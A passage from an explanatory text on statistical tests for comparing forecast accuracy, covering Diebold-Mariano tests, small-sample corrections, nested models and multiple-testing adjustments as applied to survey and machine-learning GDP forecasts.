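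In the worked example, the corrected statistic of 1.73 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test (p-value about 0.046) but not in a two-sided test (about 0.091).

A one-sided test is reasonable if the researcher chose the direction in advance and would treat a more accurate survey the same way as equal accuracy. A central bank deciding whether to replace the survey with a model might be in that position. Choosing the direction after seeing which forecaster is ahead isn't legitimate, because the test then rejects whenever the statistic is above 1.68 or below -1.68, which happens 10 percent of the time instead of 5 when the forecasters are equally accurate. Published comparisons often use one-sided tests, so it helps to check which kind each paper used before comparing p-values.

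### Why the choice of loss can change the verdict

With squared loss, the DM test checks whether the two forecasts have equal mean squared errors, and with absolute loss it checks whether they have equal mean absolute errors. Either hypothesis can be true without the other. In the earlier eight-quarter example, the model had the lower MAE but the higher RMSE. The DM statistic for one-step forecasts is therefore negative with squared loss (−0.34) and positive with absolute loss (0.64), though neither value is close to significant.

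Harvey and colleagues (2024) tested the survey's median GDP growth forecasts against an autoregression over the 152 quarters from 1982 to 2019. The p-values below are one-sided, and the alternative hypothesis is that the survey is more accurate. Forecast steps are counted from the last quarter with published data.

| Steps ahead | p-value, absolute loss | p-value, squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
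| 2 | 0.085 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.202 | 0.106 |
| 4 | 0.079 | 0.061 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.065 |

At the 5 percent level, the survey beats the autoregression only on squared loss two steps ahead and only on absolute loss five steps ahead. Squaring the errors magnifies the survey's advantage if the autoregression made the largest errors, but it also lets a few quarters dominate, which raises the standard error.

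The five-step result on squared loss also shows the problem of an unstable mean. The p-value fell from 0.065 to 0.008 when the paper's modified test allowed the average differential to change over time. The modification made little difference at the other horizons.

A two-sided test would roughly double all the p-values in the table, leaving only the one for absolute loss one step ahead below 0.05, out of ten. The table compares the survey with a simple autoregression over 38 years, so a machine-learning study with a third as many quarters and a stronger benchmark is unlikely to produce many significant results.

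Diebold and Lopez also describe the sign test, which counts how often each forecaster was closer and ignores by how much. If each forecaster is equally likely to be closer in any quarter, the number of wins behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. With 40 independent quarters, a forecaster needs at least 27 wins for a two-sided result at 5 percent. In the eight-quarter example, the model won seven times, for a p-value of 0.07, even though its RMSE was higher than the survey's. The test requires independent quarters but no estimate of a long-run variance. For two-step forecasts, the researcher can split the sample into alternate quarters, test each half at 2.5 percent, and reject the hypothesis of equal chances if either result is significant.

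### What a failure to reject means

The corrected two-sided test in the worked case did not reject equal accuracy, but this does not show that the model and the survey were equally accurate. The test would also fail to reject any other true average differential between about −0.12 and 1.56, the range within 2.02 standard errors of the estimate of 0.72. That range includes zero and also values twice as large as the estimate.

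Suppose the survey's mean squared error was 2.00 and the model's was 1.28. The model's RMSE was then 20 percent lower, a bigger improvement than most studies report. If we hold the survey's figure fixed, the range compatible with the data runs from a model RMSE 3 percent higher than the survey's to one less than half as large.

The test would also probably miss a real advantage of this size. If the true average differential were exactly 0.72, a test on 40 such quarters would reject equal accuracy only about 40 percent of the time. Raising that rate to 80 percent would take about 97 quarters, or 24 years of forecasts.

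Smaller gaps need far more data. With the same long-run variance of 6.4, the difference of 0.12 between Diebold's inflation forecasts would need about 1,700 quarters, or 427 years, to reach a statistic of 1.96. It would then be statistically significant, but the difference in RMSE would still be 3 percent.

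## Can the test be trusted with only a few dozen quarters?

Most comparisons with the survey use 40 quarters or fewer. Samples that short make small differences in accuracy hard to detect, and they can also make the Diebold-Mariano test indicate a difference between two equally accurate forecasters.

The size of a test is how often it rejects equal accuracy when the forecasters are equally accurate, and its power is how often it rejects when they aren't. A test at the 5 percent level should have a size of 5 percent. Coroneo and Iacone (2015), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples*, checked the size of the original Diebold-Mariano test by simulating 10,000 comparisons between equally accurate forecasters. The simulated errors were correlated for as many quarters as the forecasts overlapped.

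| Steps ahead | Size with 40 quarters | Size with 120 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 9.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 15.7% | 7.4% |
| 6 | 19.6% | 8.6% |

At five steps ahead, the survey's longest horizon, a researcher with 40 quarters of data would find a "significant" difference in about one in six comparisons of equally accurate forecasts.

### Why 1.96 is too low

Using the critical value of 1.96 assumes that the standard error in the DM statistic is exact, but that standard error is estimated from the same few quarters as the average loss differential. An ordinary variance calculated from 40 independent, normally distributed values is typically off by about 23 percent. The long-run variance is much harder to estimate because it depends on slow movements in the differential, and 40 quarters contain only a few. A sample of this length realistically contains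 about six independent pieces of information about the long-run variance, and an estimate based on six is typically off by 58 percent.

Underestimating the long-run variance makes the test reject too often. Suppose the true long-run variance is 6.4, as in the worked case, and the average differential over 40 quarters is 0.56. The statistic should be 1.4, below the critical value of 1.96. If the estimated variance is half the true one, the statistic rises to 1.98 and the test rejects. Overestimates don't offset this, because they lower the statistic and most statistics are already below 1.96. Using the t distribution with 39 degrees of freedom raises the critical value only to 2.02, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating an ordinary variance but not a long-run one.

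### Negative variances

The original estimator can also fail outright by producing a negative variance. Suppose the loss differential for two-step forecasts alternates between 3 and −1 for eight quarters. Its average is 1, its variance is 4 and its first autocovariance is −3.5, so the estimated long-run variance is 4 + 2(−3.5) = −3.

Long horizons make this more likely. Deviations from a sample's own average always add up to zero, and it follows that γ₀ plus twice all the autocovariances, up to lag n − 1, is exactly zero in every sample. Adding many lags from a short sample therefore tends to bring the estimate close to zero, and noise can push it below. Harvey and colleagues simulated how often this happens. These are their results for five-step forecasts by equally accurate forecasters:

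| Quarters | Negative estimates, no autocorrelation | Negative estimates, strong autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35.2% | 29.7% |
| 16 | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| 32 | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| 64 | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Autocorrelation makes negative variance estimates rarer because it raises the true variance. They are uncommon with 40 quarters, but studies of the period since the pandemic have only 13 to 17.

Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite, so a two-sided test always rejects. Harvey and colleagues compared this rule with several others at the 10 percent level. With 16 quarters, five-step forecasts and strong autocorrelation, the test rejected equal accuracy in 24.6 percent of samples under this rule. The rate was 19.8 percent when they replaced negative estimates with the ordinary variance, and 20.6 percent when they used Bartlett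 weights in those cases. Never rejecting after a negative estimate gave the lowest rate, 16.4 percent, but that is still well above 10 percent, and the rule reduces the test's power. Using Bartlett weights in every sample gave the highest rate, 27.8 percent, because the critical value was still too low.

### Fixed-b: a higher critical value

The bandwidth is the lag at which Bartlett weights reach zero, so a bandwidth of 6 includes lags 1 to 5. The usual justification for the critical value of 1.96 assumes that the sample grows without limit while the bandwidth shrinks toward zero as a share of it, which makes the variance estimate exact in the limit. But with 40 quarters, a bandwidth of 6 is 15 percent of the sample.

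The fixed-b method, which Kiefer and Vogelsang published in 2005, holds this share constant in the theory and calls it b. The variance estimate then stays uncertain however large the imagined sample becomes, and the critical value has to allow for that. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level it is approximately:

critical value = 1.96 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b² − 0.5324b³

At b = 0.15 this gives a critical value of 2.41. In the worked case, the statistic with Bartlett weights and one lag was 2.00, just above the standard critical value of 1.96. One lag means a bandwidth of 2, so b is 0.05 and the fixed-b critical value is 2.11. The result is no longer significant against that value.

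In *ForeComp*, which describes a software package for these tests, Shin and Schor (2026) simulated three-step forecasts over 25 quarters, using a large bandwidth. The same test statistics rejected equal accuracy in about 17 percent of samples with the normal critical value and about 6 percent with the fixed-b value. A larger bandwidth therefore needs the higher fixed-b critical value.

### Fixed-m: a few slow waves

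The fixed-m method estimates the long-run variance from waves instead of lags. Apart from its average, a series of 40 quarters is mathematically a sum of waves. The slowest completes one cycle in the 40 quarters, the next completes two, and so on. The periodogram measures how strongly the series moves in each wave. Up to a constant factor, its value for the wave with j cycles is:

strength of wave j = [(sum of dₜ × cos(2πjt ÷ n))² + (sum of dₜ × sin(2πjt ÷ n))²] ÷ n

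If the quarters are independent, every wave has the same expected strength, which equals the variance. Persistence makes the slow waves stronger. The method estimates the long-run variance as the average strength of the m slowest waves. This estimate can't be negative because it is an average of squares.

Each wave supplies two independent pieces of information, one from the cosine and one from the sine, so with m waves the statistic follows a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. When m = 3, there are six degrees of freedom and the 5 percent critical value is 2.45.

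Coroneo and Iacone applied both methods to forecast comparison. For fixed-b, they recommend a bandwidth equal to the square root of the number of quarters, and for fixed-m, an m equal to the cube root of that number, both rounded down.

| Quarters | Bandwidth | Fixed-b critical value | m | Fixed-m critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 3 | 2.66 | 2 | 2.78 |
| 40 | 6 | 2.41 | 3 | 2.45 |
| 120 | 10 | 2.21 | 4 | 2.31 |

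In the 2015 simulations with 40 quarters, the original test's size reached 19.6 percent, while fixed-b's stayed between 4.9 and 5.0 percent and fixed-m's between 4.0 and 4.5 percent. In the 16-quarter case above, Harvey and colleagues found that fixed-m rejected in 10.8 percent of samples, against a target of 10 percent. They recommend fixed-m for forecasts two or more steps ahead. For one-step forecasts they prefer the 1997 version of the DM test, which had the right size and more power in their simulations. However, those simulations used one-step errors without autocorrelation, which real errors often have.

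The simulation in Coroneo and Iacone's 2020 paper covers that situation. It compares a forecaster that always predicts zero with one that uses a helpful predictor but has to estimate its effect from a rolling window of past data. The simulation keeps adjusting the true effect so that using the predictor removes as much error as estimating its effect adds, which makes the two forecasters equally accurate on average. The autocorrelation of the noise in the outcome ranges from 0 to 0.8. All forecasts are one step ahead, so the original test uses only the ordinary variance.

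With 120 quarters for evaluation, 150 for estimation and an autocorrelation of 0.8, the original test rejected in 13 percent of the 10,000 samples. The problem was worse with 40 quarters for evaluation and 50 for estimation. Using Bartlett weights with the normal critical value corrected only part of it. Fixed-b and fixed-m had the right size at every level of autocorrelation. So did a bootstrap, which builds thousands of artificial samples from randomly chosen blocks of neighbouring quarters and takes the critical value from them.

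### The survey against a no-change forecast

Coroneo and Iacone then used the tests to compare the survey's median GDP forecasts with a no-change forecast of growth, which they call a random walk. They calculated squared errors against first-release outcomes and used data vintages from the time of each forecast. A positive statistic means the survey was more accurate. Horizons are counted from the survey quarter. Two asterisks mark significance at the 5 percent level and one at the 10 percent level, using each test's own critical values.

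| Period | Test | Current quarter | 1 ahead | 2 ahead | 3 ahead | 4 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–2016 | Original | 4.85** | 2.78** | 1.84* | 1.46 | 2.13** |
| | Fixed-b | 4.47** | 2.64** | 1.96* | 1.76 | 2.24** |
| | Fixed-m | 5.21** | 2.63** | 1.86* | 1.68 | 2.08* |
| 1987–1996 | Original | 3.61** | 2.28** | 2.51** | 1.51 | 3.35** |
| | Fixed-b | 3.92** | 2.18* | 2.52** | 1.68 | 2.01* |
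| | Fixed-m | 4.01** | 2.01* | 2.72** | 1.55 | 2.38* |
| 1997–2006 | Original | 2.27** | 3.21** | 1.37 | 0.87 | 1.84* |
| | Fixed-b | 2.28* | 3.01** | 1.23 | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| | Fixed-m | 2.04* | 2.71** | 1.13 | 0.84 | 1.68 |
| 2007–2016 | Original | 2.79** | 1.63 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| | Fixed-b | 2.19* | 1.59 | 1.22 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| | Fixed-m | 1.98* | 1.43 | 1.08 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Over the full 120 quarters, the three tests largely agree. Within individual decades, the survey is significantly more accurate at the 5 percent level in seven of the fifteen results under the original test, three under fixed-b and three under fixed-m. Only its advantage in current-quarter forecasts is significant under every test in every decade, and after 1996 that advantage is significant only at the 10 percent level under the two newer tests.

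Coroneo and Iacone conclude that the survey's advantage beyond the current quarter declined sharply in the last decade. The statistics alone don't establish that, because a shorter sample also lowers them. With the same average differential and variance, a third of the quarters lowers a statistic by 42 percent, so the full-sample 2.78 for one quarter ahead would become about 1.6 in a typical decade, close to the last decade's 1.63. They also point out that the financial crisis made the differential more volatile, which can hide an advantage.

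A no-change forecast of GDP growth is easy to beat because growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter. The 2015 version of the study instead used the average growth rate of the previous 60 quarters as the benchmark. Over 1985–2014, the current-quarter statistic was 2.55 on the original test, but it was 1.83 on fixed-b and 1.74 on fixed-m, and neither of those was significant at 5 percent. No test showed a significant advantage at any longer horizon, and the statistics were almost zero at three and four quarters ahead.

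Shin and Schor reproduced all the published statistics in the 2020 study and then varied the bandwidth for the current-quarter GDP forecasts of 2007–2016. With fixed-b critical values, the test rejected equal accuracy at bandwidths of 1, 2 and 3 but not at any larger one. At a bandwidth of 4, a common automatic choice, the statistic was 2.24, which exceeds the standard normal critical value of 1.96 but not the fixed-b value of 2.26. They also tried a simple alternative that splits the 40 quarters into five blocks of eight, averages the differential within each block and applies an ordinary t-test to the five averages. That statistic was 2.15, below the critical value of 2.78.

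The biggest change in the 2020 study was for unemployment. For current-quarter forecasts in 2007–2016, the original statistic was 2.83, which clearly favored the survey. It fell to 1.81 with fixed-b and 1.57 with fixed-m, neither significant even at 10 percent. The original test assumes that one-step loss differentials have no autocorrelation, but here the autocorrelation was 0.67 at lag 1 and 0.30 at lag 2. With Bartlett weights for a bandwidth of 6, those two lags alone multiply the variance by 2.5, which accounts for the whole drop from 2.83 to 1.81. Most of the persistence came from the benchmark, a no-change forecast whose errors had an autocorrelation of 0.70 at lag 1, compared with 0.26 for the survey's.

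The ECB survey gave a similar result for year-on-year GDP growth over 44 quarters. One year ahead, the statistic fell from a significant 2.09 to 1.84 with fixed-b and 1.54 with fixed-m. The only remaining evidence in the panel's favor was two years ahead, where the fixed-b statistic of 2.04 was significant at 10 percent.

### How large a gap the test can detect

Even with the correct size, the test can still miss real differences in accuracy when there are few quarters. If the loss differentials are not autocorrelated, the DM statistic is their average divided by their standard deviation, multiplied by √n. A statistic of 2 therefore requires an average differential of 0.32 standard deviations with 40 quarters and 0.55 with 13.

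Translating this into RMSE takes one more piece of information, the correlation r between the two forecasters' errors. If the errors are unbiased and normally distributed, and A and B are the two mean squared errors, then:

variance of the loss differential = 2 × (A² + B² − 2r²AB)

When the errors of the two sets of forecasts are more strongly correlated, the loss differential varies less, so the test can detect a smaller gap in accuracy. The table shows how far one RMSE must be below the other for the Diebold-Mariano statistic to reach 2.

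| Correlation between the two sides' errors | 13 quarters | 40 quarters | 120 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 29% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 19% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 32% | 14% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 24% | 10% | 6% |

A model and the survey miss many of the same shocks, so the lower rows are probably the relevant ones. Even so, if the true gap were the size shown, the statistic would exceed 2 only about half the time, because the measured gap is about as likely to be smaller than the true one as larger. With 40 quarters and a correlation of 0.9, one forecast's RMSE must be about 22 percent lower than the other's for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With the autocorrelation of 0.5 from the earlier example, 40 quarters provide only as much information as about 13 independent ones, so the first column applies.

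In Goulet Coulombe's results for 2007–2019, the neural network's 1 percent lead over the survey is far too small for any test to detect with 51 quarters. The random forest's 14 percent lead in 2022–2025 is also too small. With 13 quarters, the gap would have to be 24 percent even if the two forecasts' errors had a correlation of 0.95, before allowing for overlapping forecasts.

Actual survey errors give similar results. Shin and Schor also reproduced Stark's comparison of the survey with an autoregression over 1985–2007, about 90 quarters. The survey's RMSE was 19 percent lower for the current quarter, with a p-value of 0.02, and 7.5 percent lower for the next quarter, with a p-value of 0.44. If the errors kept behaving the same way, the 7.5 percent gap would need about 590 quarters, nearly 150 years, to become significant at 5 percent. Over 40 quarters, even the 19 percent gap would give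 a test statistic of about 1.55, which is not significant at 5 percent.

### Trading size against power

Averaging more waves can make the fixed-m test more powerful, because the variance estimate uses more information and the critical value falls. But faster waves contain less of the persistence, so the estimate becomes too low and the test again produces too many false rejections. A smaller bandwidth has the same effects on the fixed-b test.

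Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, simulated both sides of this choice with 50 quarters. One forecaster has a constant bias, and the other ignores a useful predictor. In the third column below, the forecasters are equally accurate and the predictor has an autocorrelation of 0.75. In the last column, one forecaster is more accurate and the predictor has no autocorrelation.

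| Waves averaged (m) | 5 percent critical value | False rejections | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.30 | 5.8% | 35.6% |
| 3 | 2.45 | 7.7% | 72.8% |
| 7 | 2.14 | 10.3% | 84.7% |
| 13 | 2.06 | 13.3% | 87.8% |

Going from one wave to three doubles the power and only slightly increases false rejections, while going from seven to thirteen adds very little power. This supports the cube-root rule, which gives m = 3 here. A researcher who expects little autocorrelation could reasonably choose a larger m, provided they choose it before seeing the result.

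Permutation tests avoid estimating a long-run variance. They repeatedly swap the two forecasters' labels at random and count how often the resulting gap in accuracy is at least as large as the real one. Döhrn (2019), in *Comparing Forecast Accuracy in Small Samples*, reports simulations in which such tests outperform the DM test, and finds that absolute errors are more sensitive to differences in accuracy than squared errors. But swapping labels one quarter at a time treats the quarters as independent, so this simple version doesn't suit overlapping forecasts.

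### When persistence defeats every version

Fixed-b and fixed-m work well with moderate autocorrelation, but they too break down when it is strong. In the 2024 simulations with 50 quarters and m = 3, the same difference in mean squared error led to fewer rejections as the predictor became more persistent:

| Autocorrelation of the predictor | Rejections, equal accuracy | Rejections, unequal accuracy |
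|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4% | 72.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 40.1% |
| 0.75 | 7.7% | 8.5% |
| 0.95 | 32.4% | 28.6% |

Power falls partly because a more persistent predictor also makes the losses more variable. At a persistence of 0.75, the test rejects about as often whether or not the forecasters differ in accuracy. At 0.95, it rejects often, but slightly more often when the forecasters are equally accurate than when they differ.

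Such persistence usually comes from naive benchmarks, and it can make a good forecast harder to distinguish from a bad one than from one nearly as good. Coroneo and Iacone compared an autoregression for euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2 percent over 44 quarters, from 2010 to 2020. One quarter ahead, the constant forecast's mean squared error was more than ten times the autoregression's. But inflation stayed below 2 percent for years at a time, and the loss differential had an autocorrelation of 0.86. The fixed-m test rejected equal accuracy at the 5 percent level with m = 3 but not with m = 2, and Coroneo and Iacone advise caution about the rejection because of the persistence. They recommend checking the differential for strong autocorrelation before running the test.

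## Is the test valid when the forecasts come from trained and selected models?

The Diebold-Mariano test needs only two series of forecast errors. But researchers who produce a machine-learning forecast also choose the predictors, train the model on a limited number of quarters and perhaps try twenty other models first. Econometricians disagree about how much of this process researchers can ignore when they use the test.

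### Forecasts or models

Diebold insists that the test compares forecasts and was never meant for comparing models. Saying that random forests predict GDP better than professionals do goes further than saying that these 51 random-forest forecasts were more accurate than the survey's, because it is a claim about a method and extends to quarters that nobody has scored yet.

For comparing models, Diebold prefers methods that use the full sample. If one linear regression adds predictors to another, the classical F-test on all the data is the most powerful test available, and holding back quarters for evaluation wastes information. For wider comparisons he points to measures such as the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalizes a model's in-sample error for its flexibility. For a linear regression with k coefficients and T quarters, it amounts to:

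penalized MSE = in-sample MSE × e^(2k ÷ T)

With 250 quarters, the penalty is 4 percent for 5 coefficients and 49 percent for 50. For the small neural network described earlier, which has 6,465 weights, the multiplier is a 23-digit number. This is far too large, because early stopping and averaging keep a network from using all of its freedom, but there is no agreed count to use in place of the number of weights. The survey has no coefficients and no in-sample fit. Diebold's preferred methods therefore work for choosing between two regressions, but not between a neural network and the survey. He does accept out-of-sample comparisons for learning how forecasters performed in particular historical episodes, provided the researcher uses vintage data.

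Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, defend out-of-sample tests as a protection against data mining, which here means searching through many models until one happens to fit. If a regression has four useless predictors and 50 observations, fitting them lowers the MSE by about 8 percent in that sample but raises it by about 8 percent in a fresh sample of the same size, so a useless model is at a disadvantage in an out-of-sample test.

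Their simulations measured how much searching it takes to overcome that handicap. They used a threshold that a single useless four-predictor model exceeds 5 percent of the time in sample. Trying every set of four from a pool of 25 predictors raised the in-sample rate above 70 percent. Out of sample, the rate reached 5 percent only after trying all 4,845 sets of four from a pool of 20.

The benchmark in those simulations was the true model, though, and the survey is not. If thirty models are each about as accurate as the survey after training, none starts at a disadvantage, and the best can easily beat the survey by luck. Hansen and Timmermann say that out-of-sample tests are "no panacea" and recommend reporting in-sample results too, because a good out-of-sample result is more likely to be spurious if the same model fits poorly in sample.

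### What estimation adds

A trained model's parameters differ from the ones it would have with unlimited data. West (1996), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability*, developed tests that account for the uncertainty this estimation error adds. The null hypothesis is that the two models would be equally accurate if trained on unlimited data.

Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, describe two cases in which the extra uncertainty becomes negligible in large samples: when the evaluation window is very short relative to the estimation window, and when the same loss is used for training and evaluation. In the second case, training minimizes the loss used for evaluation, and near the minimum a small error in the parameters hardly changes the expected loss. If a researcher trains on squared error and evaluates on absolute error,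 the parameters may not be near the minimum of the expected absolute error, so small errors in them can matter more. The evaluation window isn't very short here either, at 52 quarters against about 200 for training, so a DM test on the MAE may understate the uncertainty.

This theory requires forecasts that change smoothly with the parameters. A decision tree's forecast jumps when a split point moves past a single quarter's data, so the theory doesn't cover random forests or boosted trees.

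### When one model contains the other

One model nests another if it can reproduce the other's forecasts by setting some coefficients to zero. A ridge regression that includes the last four quarters of GDP growth among its 200 predictors nests a four-lag autoregression. If the other 196 predictors are useless, the two models' ideal forecasts are identical, so the loss differential between them is zero in every quarter and the DM statistic is undefined.

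In practice the coefficients are estimated from limited data, so the forecasts differ, but only through estimation noise. Clark and McCracken showed in 2001 that the usual normal critical values don't apply to such comparisons. *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* later simplified the mathematics by showing that the out-of-sample statistic for nested regressions is equivalent to a combination of ordinary tests on the coefficients. This lends some support to Diebold's view, because a researcher could run an ordinary test on all the data instead.

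Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, proposed an adjustment. If the autoregression is the true model, and we ignore the small error in estimating it, then:

larger model's error = AR's error − (larger model's forecast − AR's forecast)

In this case, nothing known in advance predicts the AR's error, so the larger model's expected squared error exceeds the AR's by the average squared gap between their forecasts. If the AR's RMSE is 2 points and the forecasts typically differ by half a point, the larger model's MSE is 4.25 instead of 4, and its relative RMSE is 1.03. The adjustment subtracts the extra 0.25 from the larger model's MSE before testing.

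A model with a relative RMSE of 1.02 can therefore beat the AR on the adjusted test, because the adjustment lowers its MSE from 4.16 to 3.91. This would be evidence that the extra predictors contain some information about growth, even though the model's forecasts were worse. Hansen and Timmermann add that compensating larger models in this way weakens the protection against data mining that the handicap provided.

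A random forest or neural network does not nest the survey, because no setting of its parameters makes its forecasts equal the panel's median. Even if the model and the survey are equally accurate, their forecasts continue to differ and the loss differential continues to vary. The exception is a model that takes the survey's forecast as an input. For example, Liu and Vasnev's correction adds a fraction of an earlier error to the survey's forecast, and it nests the survey because that fraction can be zero.

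Two models can also produce the same forecasts when neither contains the other. If nothing predicts growth a year ahead, a well-trained regression on interest rates and another on building permits will both forecast the historical average. Econometricians call such models overlapping. Corradi and colleagues add a small amount of random noise to the top and bottom of the DM statistic. The noise becomes negligible as the sample grows if the models differ, but if they coincide it dominates and gives the statistic a normal distribution, so a 5 percent test rejects 5 percent of the time.

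The drawback is that two researchers with the same data can occasionally reach different conclusions because they drew different noise. The method also requires models to be twice differentiable in their parameters, which again excludes trees, as well as neural networks that replace negative values with zero.

### Testing the whole forecasting method

Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, treat estimation error as part of what the researcher is evaluating. Forecasters have to use estimated parameters, so the test compares forecasting methods, each consisting of a model, its training procedure and its estimation window. It can favor a small, wrong model over a large, correct one if the large one has too many parameters to estimate well, whereas West's approach tends to favor the large one. The test also covers nested models and allows any training procedure,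 so it can be applied to random forests.

Their null hypothesis is that nothing known at the forecast date predicts which method will have the lower loss. To test it, the researcher picks a few variables known at that date, such as last quarter's loss differential or an indicator of recession, and checks whether they predict the next differential. If they do, the researcher can also use them to choose the method for the next forecast. If the researcher uses only a constant instead of these variables, the test for one-step forecasts is nearly the same as the original DM test.

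The theory requires the estimation window to stay below a fixed length while the number of forecasts grows without limit. As long as old quarters drop out, estimation error never disappears and nested models never become identical. Giacomini and White state that this rules out expanding windows, which are common in machine-learning comparisons, including Goulet Coulombe's. With an expanding window, estimation error shrinks over time, so the average loss differential drifts. Diebold thinks the drift may be small enough to ignore. In a linear regression, the variance due to estimation is roughly proportional to one divided by the number of training quarters, so going from 188 quarters to 239 over thirteen years reduces it by about a fifth, which is probably a minor violation of the requirement.

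A rolling window meets the condition but creates another problem. McCracken (2019), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, notes that successive forecasts share nearly all of their training data, so the loss differential can be autocorrelated for almost as many lags as the window has quarters, even for one-step-ahead forecasts. A 100-quarter window can produce autocorrelation up to lag 99, but with 52 forecasts we can't estimate it beyond lag 51. The theory assumes that the forecasts are many relative to the length of the training window, and comparisons with the survey usually have few forecasts and a long window.

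### Objections to the Giacomini-White test

McCracken's main counterexample uses a model that is never retrained. Suppose growth has a true average of 0.2 plus unpredictable noise with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster always predicts zero, and the other always predicts the average of the same 25 past observations. Using the wrong average adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the first forecaster's expected squared error and, averaged over all possible training samples, 1 ÷ 25 = 0.04 to the second's, so the two are equally accurate on average. But the second forecaster never updates its estimate, so it stays more accurate than the first if its 25 observations happened to average 0.25, and less accurate if they averaged 0.5. With enough quarters, the test detects this lasting difference and always rejects equal accuracy.

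McCracken (2020) published this in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* as a refutation of claims by Diebold and by Giacomini and White. The mean and variance of the loss differential are stable here, but its autocorrelation never fades. The rejection is a mistake only if the researcher draws a conclusion about the training method rather than about this particular trained model. That risk arises with any large pretrained model that stays frozen throughout the evaluation.

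A different objection concerns how strict the conditional null hypothesis is. For squared error, the expected loss differential given what is known at the forecast date is:

(model's forecast − survey's forecast) × (2 × expected growth − model's forecast − survey's forecast)

If the two forecasts differ, their expected squared errors are equal only when expected growth lies exactly halfway between them. With a survey forecast of 2.5 and a model forecast of 3.5, expected growth would have to be exactly 3, and it would have to fall at the midpoint again every quarter. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, argue that this can't hold for models with estimated parameters in the settings they study.

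McCracken (2020), in a later paper also titled *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, constructed a case where the null hypothesis holds, but considers it very unlikely in economic data. He notes that one bank's inflation forecast can't be conditionally equal to two other banks' forecasts unless those two are identical. By the same logic, the survey can't match both a random forest and a neural network in this sense. The test would still be useful if it detected departures from the null, but in McCracken's simulations its power was usually low with fewer than 1,000 forecasts.

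The weaker hypothesis of equal accuracy on average remains sensible. Zhu and Timmermann suggest testing it with the t-test on block averages that Shin and Schor also tried. In one of their simulations, with skewed outcomes, 100 forecasts and a rolling window of 30, the Giacomini-White test falsely rejected in 10.3 percent of samples, the DM test with Bartlett weights in 11.8 percent and a two-block test in 5.1 percent. With only two blocks, however, the critical value is 12.7, so the test would miss most real differences.

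Someone who only needs to choose a forecast may not want a significance test. In *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, Costantini and Kunst (2018) simulated the choice between a simple autoregression and a slightly richer model, with 50 or 100 observations. They compared picking whichever model had the lower MSE over the second half of the sample with picking the richer model only if its lead was also significant at 5 percent. Requiring significance often made the next forecast worse, particularly with the Giacomini-White test or with a DM test that used normal critical values. However, with 50 observations, a DM test with corrected critical values helped when the simple model was true or nearly true.

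### Thirty models and one winner

Suppose a paper compares five models with the survey at three horizons over two periods, and uses a one-sided 5 percent test each time. If all the forecasts are equally good and the thirty tests are independent, the chance of at least one false win for a model is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of tests. With 40 quarters and 30 tests, the critical value rises from 1.68 to about 3.1. This is safe but often too strict, because the tests are far from independent. The tests all use the same outcomes and survey errors, and many of the models share training data.

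In the earlier worked case, the model's statistic of 1.73 passed a one-sided 5 percent test. But if that model was the best of thirty independent ones, all as accurate as the survey, the best statistic would reach 1.73 about 76 percent of the time. If the thirty were near copies of each other, this would happen close to 5 percent of the time.

Halbert White, Giacomini's co-author, published a method in 2000 that estimates where between these extremes a given set of models lies. His "reality check" tests the hypothesis that no model in the set has a lower expected loss than the benchmark, here the survey:

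1. For each model, calculate the average loss differential against the survey, and note the largest.
2. Build an artificial history with the block bootstrap, using the same quarters for every model so that the correlations between models survive.
3. Recalculate each model's average in the artificial history and subtract its original average. This imitates a world in which every model is exactly as good as the survey.
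4. Record the largest result, and repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times.
5. The p-value is the share of artificial histories whose largest result is at least as big as the real one.

Because of step 3, adding bad models to the set makes it harder for a good one to pass. After the subtraction, a bad model counts as equal to the survey. If its errors vary widely, it often produces the largest artificial result, even though it has no chance of producing the largest real one. Hansen modified the method in 2005, according to the review *Forecasting* (2020). His test of superior predictive ability divides each average by its standard error, so volatile models no longer dominate. It also leaves clearly inferior models at their own poor level in the artificial histories. With 40 quarters, "clearly inferior" means a statistic below about −1.6.

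The model confidence set (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) needs no benchmark, so it treats the survey the same way as the models. The procedure tests whether all the forecasters have the same expected loss, removes the worst performer if the test rejects, and repeats until the test no longer rejects. The remaining set contains the best forecaster with a chosen level of confidence, such as 90 percent. Because 40 quarters are rarely enough to distinguish forecasters whose RMSEs differ by a few percent, the set will usually include the survey and most of the models, which reflects the uncertainty better than a ranking does.

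These corrections work only if the researcher includes every model tried, even those left out of the paper. They also can't account for the models other researchers tried. Dozens of teams have tested models on the same quarters of American GDP, and journal editors presumably find a model that beats the professionals more interesting than one that doesn't.

### Tuning and random seeds

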